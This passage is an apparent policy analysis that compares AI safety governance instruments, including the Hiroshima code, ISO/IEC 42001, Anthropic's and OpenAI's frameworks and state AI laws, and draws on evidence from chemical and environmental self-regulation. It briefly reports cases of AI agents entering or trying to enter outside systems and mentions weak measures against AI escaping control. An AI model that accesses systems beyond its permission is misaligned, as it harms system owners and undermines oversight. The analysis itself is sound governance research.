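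Much of the evidence comes from the companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes very badly, and a warning in Anthropic's stock-market filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The plaintiffs also cite the July hack and other cases in which AI agents entered or tried to enter outside systems, and argue that the companies have no reliable way to control what they build.

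The plaintiffs are asking a judge to decide that frontier development itself is unlawful, not that a company broke the Hiroshima code or misused a certificate. That is a much bigger step than enforcing a promise, and judges are usually reluctant to take such steps without a statute that plainly requires them. Private plaintiffs under this law must also show that they lost money or property. The suit may still force the companies to explain their safeguards in court.

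A victory for the plaintiffs could also make executives less candid about the dangers, since saying less would give future plaintiffs less to quote. But companies can't go entirely quiet, because California bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a company that sells shares to the public has to disclose serious risks to investors.

California's Unfair Competition Law might one day help outsiders enforce the state's AI act. Only the Attorney General can collect the act's civil penalties, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that California, unlike New York and Illinois, did not expressly rule out private suits. Plaintiffs often use the Unfair Competition Law to seek a court order against a breach of another statute. It is an open question whether they could do so when a developer ignores its own framework.

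By contrast, Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports an earlier antitrust suit, filed in September, claiming that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. Agreements between rivals to hold back a product are suspect under competition law, but such an agreement is what would help Alder and Birch. A shared voluntary promise to wait therefore carries a legal risk that an individual promise does not. A statute ordering every developer to wait would largely remove this risk, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than making a deal with one another. This is one of the better arguments for legislation, and it should appeal to companies as well as their critics.

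### OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules

OpenAI published its blueprint on 2 June 2026. The company wants Congress to pass a national law based on the requirements that California, New York and Illinois share, with published frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection and yearly outside audits. The audits would be based on common standards, so that one audit could serve several jurisdictions. Companies that failed to comply would face "enforceable consequences", though OpenAI doesn't suggest the size of any penalty.

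Before public release, the most capable models would also have to undergo evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that already tests some models under voluntary agreements. CAISI would recommend safeguards, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them.

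Khan's main objection is about timing. OpenAI wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Congress could do that in a day, but CAISI would need years to develop the tests, definitions and supply of qualified assessors that the new system requires, so the state laws would be gone before the federal one worked. For example, several duties depend on the term "severe risk", which OpenAI leaves undefined. Khan also thinks government staff might assess frontier laboratories faster and more independently than a new private industry would, since there are only about five to assess.

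OpenAI would thus have CAISI define "adequate" safeguards later, together with the companies it will measure. That may be unavoidable, because the companies have the models and much of the expertise, but it gives them a large say in what the law will mean.

Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a stronger system. Khan describes it as a testing regime modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse a release that fails. A company that disagrees with the evaluators would have to delay its release, rather than just explain itself in public as OpenAI's version requires.

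Neither proposal is law, and the Trump administration has been hostile to the state acts that OpenAI wants to build on. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. California's act does not apply where federal law overrides it. Swenson notes that Congress may become more eager to regulate now that Democrats have won control. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects California, New York and Illinois to shape national practice until Congress acts, since many developers will probably follow the strictest common standard everywhere.

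CSIS also found that modest state bills that mirror what the industry already does have become law, while more demanding ones have failed. California and New York both removed compulsory outside evaluations before passing their acts, and the newer bills dropped the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. American law has so far made company frameworks compulsory, with penalties for breaking them, but hasn't made them much stricter. The EU covers more models and a wider range of harms, and can impose far larger fines, but its rules still rely on a code that companies helped to write.

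### Who can enforce each instrument

| Instrument | Who can enforce it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | The European Commission, through its AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | Nobody directly; the Commission enforces the Act behind it | None of its own, but a company that abandons it must show compliance another way |
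| California's frontier AI act | The state Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The state Attorney General; a new state office for registration | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million; $1,000 a day for registration failures |
| Illinois's AI safety act, from January 2027 (audits from 2028) | The state Attorney General | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
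| US federal law on deceptive practices | The FTC | Usually an order first, then more than $50,000 for each violation of it |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Public prosecutors, and private plaintiffs who have lost money or property | Court orders and repayment; prosecutors can also seek up to $2,500 per violation |
| A contract that requires a certificate | The customer | Cancellation or damages, depending on the contract |

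## Do shared standards demand as much as company frameworks?

Laws such as California's mostly hold a developer to what it has put in writing. A developer that relies on the Hiroshima code or ISO/IEC 42001 instead of its own framework has promised less about the most severe risks, because neither text contains a risk threshold. But the two texts often require more than company frameworks do on bias, privacy and routine risk management.

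### Four documents side by side

Anthropic and OpenAI have two of the most detailed company frameworks. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest version in early December. OpenAI may soon replace its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In August, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that a new version was on the way.

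| | Hiroshima code | ISO/IEC 42001 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named severe risks | Weapons, cyberattacks, attacks on infrastructure, models that copy themselves | None; the company identifies its own | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself |
| Risk thresholds | None | The company sets its own risk criteria | Four, such as AI that can "significantly help" people with basic training make a weapon | "High" and "Critical" levels |
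| Tests before release | Internal and independent testing, as part of "appropriate measures" | Risk and impact assessments; the company chooses the tests | A published analysis if the new model is "significantly more capable" | Tests against the thresholds, with a report to an internal safety group |
| Security of model weights | A secure environment with limited access | Depends on the company's risk assessment | "Maintain or improve" current protections | Detailed controls at High, but not at Critical |
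| Duty to halt | "Should not" release systems that pose "substantial risks" | None; managers may accept the remaining risk | Delay "as needed", in two competitive situations | No release at High until safeguards are sufficient; "halt further development" at Critical |
| Outside review | Independent testers | An auditor, if the company wants a certificate | A yearly check on procedures; a full review of some risk reports | Security audits at High; other outside tests at OpenAI's discretion |
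| Incident reporting | "Work towards" sharing information with governments and others | Controls on informing users, which a company may leave out | Staff can report breaches of the policy; no duty to tell a government | No specific information promised to anyone |
| Everyday harms | Discrimination, disinformation, personal data, copyright | Assessments of effects on people and society | Left to other policies | Left to other policies |

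Thresholds make the biggest difference between company frameworks and shared standards. If a company has published a threshold, an outsider can ask whether a model has reached it, and the answer is roughly yes or no. Under the Hiroshima code alone, the outsider has to argue about whether the company's measures were "appropriate".

Anthropic's policy on halting is closer to the shared texts than its reputation suggests. Anthropic promises to delay a model if the company has a clear lead over every competitor, or if it has strong evidence that all competitors at its level have strong safety measures. Both promises cover only "highly capable" models, meaning those that have crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, so a dangerous result in biology would not trigger either one. In other cases, Anthropic "would strongly consider" a pause.

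On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could catch up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described the company's recent steps as voluntary, and a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) partly defended the looser policy. They thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it wouldn't follow in practice. But they also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

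### A model that helps with a biological weapon

Suppose Larkfield, the invented laboratory from earlier, tests its newest model with volunteers who have undergraduate science degrees. Those who use the model get much closer to a workable plan for a known biological weapon than those who use only a search engine. Larkfield had planned to launch the model in three weeks. The document it has adopted determines what it has to do now.

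#### The Hiroshima code

Under the code, Larkfield should take "appropriate measures" to reduce the risk, and should not release a model that poses "substantial risks" to safety. Real help with a biological weapon is surely a substantial risk, so Larkfield should probably delay the release. But its managers also decide when their fixes have made the risk small enough, and nobody can overrule them.

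If Larkfield launches the model, it should publish its test results in a transparency report, but outsiders may never learn them if it keeps the model for internal use. Larkfield should also "work towards" sharing information about risks with governments, though the code sets no deadline.

#### ISO/IEC 42001

Larkfield has to compare the result with its own risk criteria. If those criteria rule out any help with weapons, the company must write a plan to treat the risk and have designated managers approve it. If the criteria are vague, the same managers could accept the risk and launch on schedule.

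An auditor might see the paperwork at the next yearly visit, but only if the certificate covers model testing and the auditor samples that record. By then the model could have been on sale for months, and Larkfield doesn't have to tell the public anything.

#### Anthropic's policy

If Larkfield had adopted Anthropic's text, the result would cross the first of the four thresholds. Larkfield could then launch only with protections at least as strong as those Anthropic already uses for this risk. These include automatic filters that block dangerous exchanges, filter exemptions for trusted users only, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and security controls against theft. If the protections were already running, Larkfield could keep its launch date.

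The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, would make "the ultimate determination" and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If their case for going ahead relied heavily on rival models being dangerous anyway, the board and the trust would both have to approve it first.

At least 200 employees would get the full risk report, and the public would get a redacted version. But Anthropic's risk reports don't cover models it uses only internally unless they pose unusual risks of sabotage or of automating research. Help with biological weapons isn't one of those risks, so Larkfield could use the model internally without publishing the result. In the May 2025 version of its framework, Anthropic also promised to notify the US government when a model needed stronger than basic protections, but version 3.4 doesn't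 include that promise.

#### OpenAI's framework

Under OpenAI's framework, the model would reach the "High" level, and Larkfield could not release it until its safeguards had sufficiently minimized the risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group would review the test results and planned safeguards, then make a recommendation. The company's leaders would decide, and they could do so without the group. A board committee could review their decision, and the board could reverse it.

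OpenAI commits to publishing information about its tests for major deployments, so the public would probably learn the result at launch. If OpenAI decided not to launch, the public would learn much less, as it would under the other documents.

OpenAI's threshold compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, according to the wording quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Under that wording, Larkfield couldn't argue that its model adds nothing because a rival's chatbot already gives the same help. It could argue this under Meta's framework, because Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack.

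#### A real threshold

OpenAI faced a similar case with cyberattacks in August 2026, when it decided that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level and paused some of its frontier training, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that level and needed stronger safeguards before release. A company with only the Hiroshima code or an ISO certificate would have had no published level to measure Astra against or report reaching.

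### How company frameworks scored

A framework can have a threshold and still be weak. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers from the non-profit SaferAI graded all twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They scored each criterion from 0%, if the company didn't mention the subject, to 100%, and gave vague wording such as "we may consider" a lower score than a firm promise. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it for consistency.

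Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, G42 at 24%, Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied its competitors' best answer to every criterion.

| Area | Lowest and highest score | Median | Best answers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7% to 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 5% to 28% | 17% | 39% |
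| Reducing risks | 5% to 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 7% to 49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 8% to 34% | 18% | 54% |

The researchers graded what companies had written rather than what they do, and deliberately chose a benchmark from industries with decades of practice, so a score of 18% doesn't mean that a company is 18% safe. A company could also score well for a threshold that is far too high. The combined score is more informative because it shows that the median company could triple its score by making promises that some competitor has already made.

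The frameworks were weakest in these areas:

- **Unknown risks.** No company scored above 10% for looking for kinds of risk that aren't already on its list.
- **Acceptable risk.** No company specified how likely a given amount of harm would have to be before it was too much. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't give a probability.
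- **Measurable safeguards.** No company set a figure that its safeguards must reach, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them.
- **Loss of control.** The median score for measures against AI that escapes human control was 6%. Companies mostly described research they hoped to do.
- **Independent findings.** All twelve got 0% for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

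Even on halting, supposedly the great strength of company frameworks, no company scored above 50%. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored 50%, though xAI wrote only that it "may" shut a system down. Companies that hedge like this use much the same language as the G7's Hiroshima code.

SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. SaferAI disclosed its role and published its reasons for all 780 scores, so sceptics can check whether it was generous to G42.

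#### Changes since the scoring

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, and when the researchers scored them again, both lost marks. xAI had dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had replaced the names of three internal oversight councils with "appropriate governance function". It had also removed some of the detail from its thresholds, including a figure for how much a model would have to speed up AI research.

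Anthropic's score of 34% is for the May 2025 version of its framework. Version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause training, which would presumably lower the score. Anthropic might regain some marks on independent findings, because version 3.4 lets outside reviewers of its risk reports publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic, as long as they protect confidential information.

However, Anthropic has to arrange such a review only if the trust requests one, or if a report both covers a highly capable model and leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk. GovAI still thinks the new reports rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose about itself.

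### Safeguards without a named risk

A company framework usually connects a risk to a response, but most large companies don't make that connection in public. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. They used a language model to find passages about 24 kinds of AI risk, and people checked the results.

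Of the 100 largest companies, 32 did not publicly acknowledge any AI risk. Companies mentioned discrimination most often (41), followed by weapons and cyberattacks (35). Only four acknowledged that AI might develop dangerous capabilities, such as deception or the ability to spread by itself. Among the 13 that build general-purpose models, 11 mentioned discrimination and two mentioned misalignment.

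The researchers had also planned to match every safeguard to the risk it was meant to reduce, but gave up because companies rarely supplied enough detail. If a bank announces that it trains its staff and reviews its AI models, for example, a reader can't tell whether it is worried about biased lending, leaked data or fraud, or whether the training would help with any of them. The researchers could report only that 71 of the 100 largest companies described at least one safeguard.

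Companies may well do more than they publish. The sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic because the researchers chose from publicly traded companies. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, though the researchers say the bank did not influence the data or the analysis.

Even version 2.0 of the Hiroshima reporting framework doesn't close this gap, because it has no questions about which AI risks companies face or which safeguards address each risk. Saeri and colleagues point out that a company could therefore file a complete report without naming any risks.

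ISO/IEC 42001 comes closer, because a company has to justify every control it includes or leaves out in its Statement of Applicability. The auditor sees these reasons, but the public usually doesn't. Saeri and colleagues want companies to report against a fixed list of controls, like the one in the standard, and to name the risk that each control addresses. A certified company already has much of this material, so reporting it this way should take fairly little extra work.

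Under the proposal, all large companies would report on a few common risks, such as cyberattacks that use AI. Each company would also report on the risks that matter most in its industry and those that come with its role as a developer or user of AI. A shared standard like this could be specific without requiring, for example, a supermarket to report on pathogens.

### Where the shared texts require more

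Everyday harms are the clearest case of shared standards demanding more than company frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), company frameworks focus mainly on weapons, cyberattacks and AI that acts autonomously. Most offer nothing useful to a person whose job application an AI system unfairly rejects. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the company to assess how its system could affect that person, and the Hiroshima code covers discrimination and personal data.

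Anthropic and OpenAI do have rules about such harms in other documents. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), for instance, clarified its requirements for high-risk uses in health and finance and gathered its rules on deceptive campaigns into one section. But a usage policy mainly restricts what customers may do with a model, while an impact assessment requires the company to examine what its own system does to people, even when every customer follows the rules.

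The Hiroshima code covers these subjects broadly but in little detail. *The Gender Code* (2025) found that it never mentions gender explicitly, and that readers have to infer protection for women from its general language about fairness and non-discrimination. A company could therefore follow the code without checking whether its model treats women worse than men. The code also contains no explicit call for diversity in AI development teams.

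ISO/IEC 42001 is also stricter about management. A company must audit itself and have its managers review the findings. In SaferAI's assessment, seven of the twelve company frameworks scored 0% for internal audit, including OpenAI's, Meta's and Amazon's. The standard requires designated managers to approve any remaining risk, whereas only Microsoft's framework clearly identified who is responsible for each risk. SaferAI found the biggest gap between typical and best practice in governance, where companies could copy methods that banks and airlines have used for decades.

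OpenAI and Amazon Web Services both hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, so they must already carry out internal audits of whatever the certificates cover. They haven't promised to audit their safety frameworks as well.

Under the Hiroshima code, companies should consider whether their models could help with cyberattacks, a severe risk that none of Anthropic's four thresholds covers. A company that copied those thresholds and ignored the code would leave this risk out of its rules. The code's advantage is modest, though, because it doesn't specify how much help is too much.

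### Could a shared text be as strict?

Shared texts can call for thresholds, as the EU's code for general-purpose AI and the Seoul commitments both do. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the Seoul promise to halt as "a strong pre-commitment". But each company still sets its own thresholds, so both texts are less specific than a good company framework.

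Anthropic's policy contains the best evidence that shared rules could be stricter than company ones. For each threshold, it lists what Anthropic plans to do and, in a separate column, the more demanding measures the whole industry should take. For example, the industry measures for AI that can automate research require a developer to be able to show that even its own chief executive couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe, and that well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to cause one by stealing the weights.

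Anthropic won't promise to meet these standards on its own, for much the same reason that Alder wouldn't wait alone. It would prefer outside bodies to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their models and whether that case is good enough. Anthropic suggests that auditors and standards bodies could do this on a voluntary basis until governments arrange it.

A standards committee that took up the offer would first have to agree on how much help with a weapon is too much. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021, while Meta's threshold applies only if no other tool could give the same help. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to release under OpenAI's rule but acceptable under Meta's.

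## Do voluntary commitments and certificates change what firms do?

Comparing the texts of frameworks and standards doesn't show whether they change what companies do, because a company can ignore a strict framework or improve its habits under a loose standard. Finding out requires looking at what companies did after they signed, and preferably also at what similar companies did without signing. Researchers have barely begun to do this for AI, but they have done it many times for chemical plants and factories, where governments measured the pollution.

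### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed a year later. They promised, among other things, to have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangers, to share information about risks, to protect model weights, and to reward people who report flaws.

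In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from insiders. They looked for answers in what each company had itself published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

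OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had joined only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53%.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven of the 16 scoring zero. Rewards for reporting flaws were next lowest at 34%, which is surprising because such rewards only work if people know about them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government.

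Some of the high scores mean little. The companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated content, but half of them don't make audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. All 16 got credit for joining a forum for sharing information because they belonged to the same government consortium. All 16 also described what their models can do, which they would have done anyway to sell the models.

A company with a low score, even a zero, may have done more than it disclosed. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish evidence, and a company has a decent reason not to reveal how it guards its model weights.

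More importantly, the scores can't show what the commitments changed, because there are none from before July 2023 and none for companies that never signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices were closer to what the commitments required. If so, the White House mostly got promises from companies that were already doing much of what they promised.

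Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories report publicly, perhaps after six months, on what they did to meet each commitment. They also want those reports to help show whether companies acted differently because of the commitments. The Hiroshima questionnaire provides regular reports, but even complete, honest answers would not establish whether the commitments changed what companies did.

### Who kept the Seoul promise

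The main promise from Seoul, to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025, is easier to check. Twenty companies eventually signed.

| What the company did | Number | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Had already published a framework | 3 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Published one afterwards | 9 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Published something else | 2 | IBM, Samsung |
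| Had published none by December 2025 | 6 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

The deadline clearly influenced some firms. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published in the first ten days of February 2025, as the summit approached, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. xAI published only a draft and promised a revised version within three months, but took about six.

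After the summit, the number of companies with published frameworks stopped growing. METR counted twelve in March 2025 and the same twelve in December. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework in June 2026. Only nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds, so fewer than half of the twenty signatories had published such thresholds.

Publishing a document is a small change in conduct, but there are some signs of larger changes. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models could help novices develop biological weapons. A good framework requires this kind of response. OpenAI also paused some training in August 2026 when its Astra model approached a threshold.

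These companies might have done the same without a written rule, since no firm wants to be known for a chatbot that helped with a biological attack. There is also evidence that a framework doesn't always restrain a firm. OpenAI had one when, as the *New York Times* reported, executives pushed ahead with tests that lacked adequate security checks. These episodes are too few to establish how often a framework changes a decision.

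### Responsible Care, a code without penalties

The chemical industry had a similar problem in the 1980s. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most of the public didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so the whole industry suffered. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of people with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14%.

In 1989 the American industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt. It contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. A company had to have a programme for reducing waste, for example, but chose the size of the reduction. Each year it assessed its own progress and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. No outsider had to check these assessments, and in the code's first decade the association didn't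 expel anyone for falling short.

King and Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. American plants have to report their toxic emissions to the government, so the researchers could follow each plant from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry.

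The firms that joined tended to be larger, better known and more polluting than their peers. After joining, they improved no faster than before. From 1990, non-members cut their emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster than in the late 1980s, while members cut theirs only about two points faster.

The main doubt is whether members differed from other firms in ways the data missed. For instance, they may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. When King and Lenox measured improvement relative to similar plants and allowed for lasting differences between firms, the members' shortfall was no longer statistically significant. King and Lenox therefore don't insist that the code made members worse, though they found no sign that it helped.

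#### Why dirty firms joined

A code without penalties is most attractive to companies that want to hide poor practices. If a member's plant has an accident, the company can argue that it was following accepted industry practice. Membership takes little effort, because nobody checks whether the company does what the code requires.

A shared code can also hide differences between companies. Without one, each firm responds to public pressure in its own way, and outsiders can learn something from the response. King and Lenox call the common code a "smoke screen" because it makes good and bad firms look alike. A common text makes companies easier to compare only if it shows differences in their performance, which complicates the usual argument that shared AI standards make comparison easier. Two AI developers that both "follow the Hiroshima code" look the same, but anyone who reads Anthropic's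 and Cohere's own frameworks can see at once that they are very different.

The 2023 White House signatories don't clearly fit this pattern. The six that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group, scored 74% on average, against 41% for the other companies. But the White House scores reward disclosure, and large companies with safety staff publish more. There is no equivalent of the toxic emissions data to show whether the six companies are safer.

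#### More pollution, fewer accidents

Later researchers tried harder to separate the effect of Responsible Care from existing differences between firms that joined and firms that didn't. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They used factors that should affect whether a firm joins but not how much its plants pollute, such as whether it belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so this increase offset roughly four years of progress. The estimate could be wrong, because a firm's earlier membership may be related to its pollution in some other way.

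The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership reduced accidents by 69%, or about three a year for every 100 plants. A simpler method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of 0.66 per 100 plants. Both estimates indicate that the code helped, but the first is more than four times the second.

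Perhaps the difference depends on who is harmed. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and stops production, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. A company that learns how to prevent explosions therefore has a strong reason to do so. If AI firms behave similarly, a voluntary code may help them protect their model weights, which are valuable to them, but do much less to prevent harm to other people.

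In 2005 Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory for all participants. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* compared members with similar non-members before and after the change, using data on 1,460 facilities over 15 years. Certification had no statistically significant effect on accidents. The study could have missed a modest benefit because accidents are rare, but the result is still disappointing for anyone who expects an auditor to fix a weak code.

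### ISO 14001, the environmental relative of ISO/IEC 42001

ISO 14001, an environmental standard from 1996, has a better record and is a closer match for ISO/IEC 42001. Both are management-system standards that outside auditors can certify, and both let companies set their own targets.

In *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 American plants that were major sources of air pollution under the Clean Air Act. Certified plants reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after the researchers allowed for each plant's earlier emissions, its record of obeying the law and the factors that led it to seek a certificate.

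In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash also looked at how long 3,709 plants, 151 of them certified, spent in breach of clean-air rules. They estimated that certification reduced the time in breach by about seven percentage points, or 25 days a year. This is a worthwhile improvement from a standard that doesn't require plants to show better compliance with the law.

Well-run plants may be more likely to get certified, so their existing good management could be mistaken for an effect of the certificate. The researchers therefore estimated how likely each plant was to join and adjusted the comparison for that. In this sample, the plants most likely to join had middling compliance records, while those that always or never obeyed the rules mostly stayed out.

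Most of the 25-day gap comes from the statistical adjustment. On the reported averages, certified plants were in breach 11.4% of the time and uncertified plants 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. The adjustment relies partly on the assumption that a plant's emissions affect its legal record only by making it more likely to seek a certificate. Potoski and Prakash defend this by arguing that the rules mostly concern equipment and procedures, not the amount a plant emits, but a sceptic could reasonably want more justification.

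*ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, by Nemati, Zheng and Hu, lists four earlier studies that found no relationship between the standard and environmental performance. In data on more than 80,000 Mexican facilities, plants that regulators had recently fined were more likely to get certified. After certification, regulators fined them as often as similar plants without certificates.

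#### Certificates without the daily work

One reason for the mixed results is that some plants get the certificate and then neglect the standard. When researchers measured how well certified plants carried out ISO 14001, the careful ones had better environmental performance than uncertified plants. The careless ones did no better, and overall, certified and uncertified plants did not differ significantly. This doesn't prove that the standard helped the careful plants, since a well-managed plant would probably both follow procedures and pollute less.

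How fully a company follows a standard seems to depend on who is monitoring it. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that ISO-certified firms in China chose their level of compliance strategically, based on what their customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored them and what penalties the firms expected. So two firms with the same certificate could behave quite differently because one had a demanding customer.

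A certificate may also be useful even if it doesn't change what its holder does. Foster and Gutierrez (2016) used satellite-based estimates of air quality to study Mexico's Clean Industry Program, a voluntary certification scheme. Plants that could comply cheaply were more likely to join, and joining had little effect on their emissions. But total emissions fell because regulators used the certificates to decide which plants to inspect and could concentrate on the uncertified ones.

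An AI regulator could likewise spend less time inspecting certified developers. This would work only if careful developers were the ones getting certified and the certificate covered the activities that worry the regulator. A developer like Larkfield, whose certificate covers only its API, should not have its training inspected any less.

### What the better schemes had in common

King lists the features that effective programmes share: pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation; clear and impartial evaluation, often by third parties; and a forum in which members can revise the rules (Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*).

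America's nuclear industry had most of these. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, reactor operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another. King and Lenox cite research that credits it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute was backed by a government regulator that could close a plant. It twice passed its own assessment of a member to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The industry was also small, and regulation limited competition, so a company that spent money on safety was less likely to lose business to one that didn't.

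The table applies the main conditions to the AI texts.

| Condition | Hiroshima reports | ISO/IEC 42001 | Company frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | None | Yes, by an auditor the company chooses, within a scope the company chooses | Mostly by invitation; Illinois will require audits of large developers from 2028 |
| Sanctions | Removal from a web page | Loss of the certificate | None of their own, but California can fine a large developer that breaks its framework |
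| Measurable outcome | None | None that applies to every company | Thresholds in some, which the company tests itself |
| Pressure from buyers or regulators | Little so far | Some customers require a certificate | EU and state regulators; few customers ask for more than a published text |

The Hiroshima reports look most like the early Responsible Care programme. Companies assess themselves and describe their own procedures, and so far as anyone knows the OECD has never removed a company for a false answer. Chemical companies sent their assessments to their own association, but the Hiroshima reports are public, so journalists and researchers can compare a company's claims with its conduct. The Brookings study found, however, that the claims are often too general to contradict.

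ISO/IEC 42001 resembles ISO 14001, but a good result for one doesn't show that the other works. All the plants that Potoski and Prakash studied were already subject to clean-air law, and government inspectors visited them about once a year on average. Potoski and Prakash are careful not to claim that ISO 14001 would still work if the law were weaker. An AI developer can hold a certificate in a country with hardly any binding rules about AI, where its auditor may be the only outsider who examines its practices.

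An auditor hired by the company it audits can also have a conflict of interest, as Pande and Ryan (2023) point out in slides on environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. They and two colleagues had tested a remedy there in a two-year experiment. Some plants kept hiring their own auditors. For others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had someone else repeat some of their measurements. Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

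This is the most persuasive evidence here that auditing can change conduct, because plants were assigned to the new system at random, so better firms couldn't choose it. It also suggests a reform for AI, in which companies would pay into a common fund and someone else would choose the auditor. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 certification nor the outside assessment in the 2026 White House accord works this way.

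Company frameworks come closest to the nuclear model where a law now requires companies to follow them. Before such laws, a framework had no independent inspector and no penalty, so following it depended on the company's own resolve. Its one advantage over Responsible Care was that each company had its own framework, so a company with a weak one couldn't point to a code shared by the whole industry.

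### Why a catastrophe is harder to measure than pollution

Researchers could count something that every factory in these studies produced each year, but frontier AI companies mostly promise to prevent events that have not happened. Even for chemical plants, King and Lenox measured pollution rather than accidents because accidents were too rare to judge much about a firm from them.

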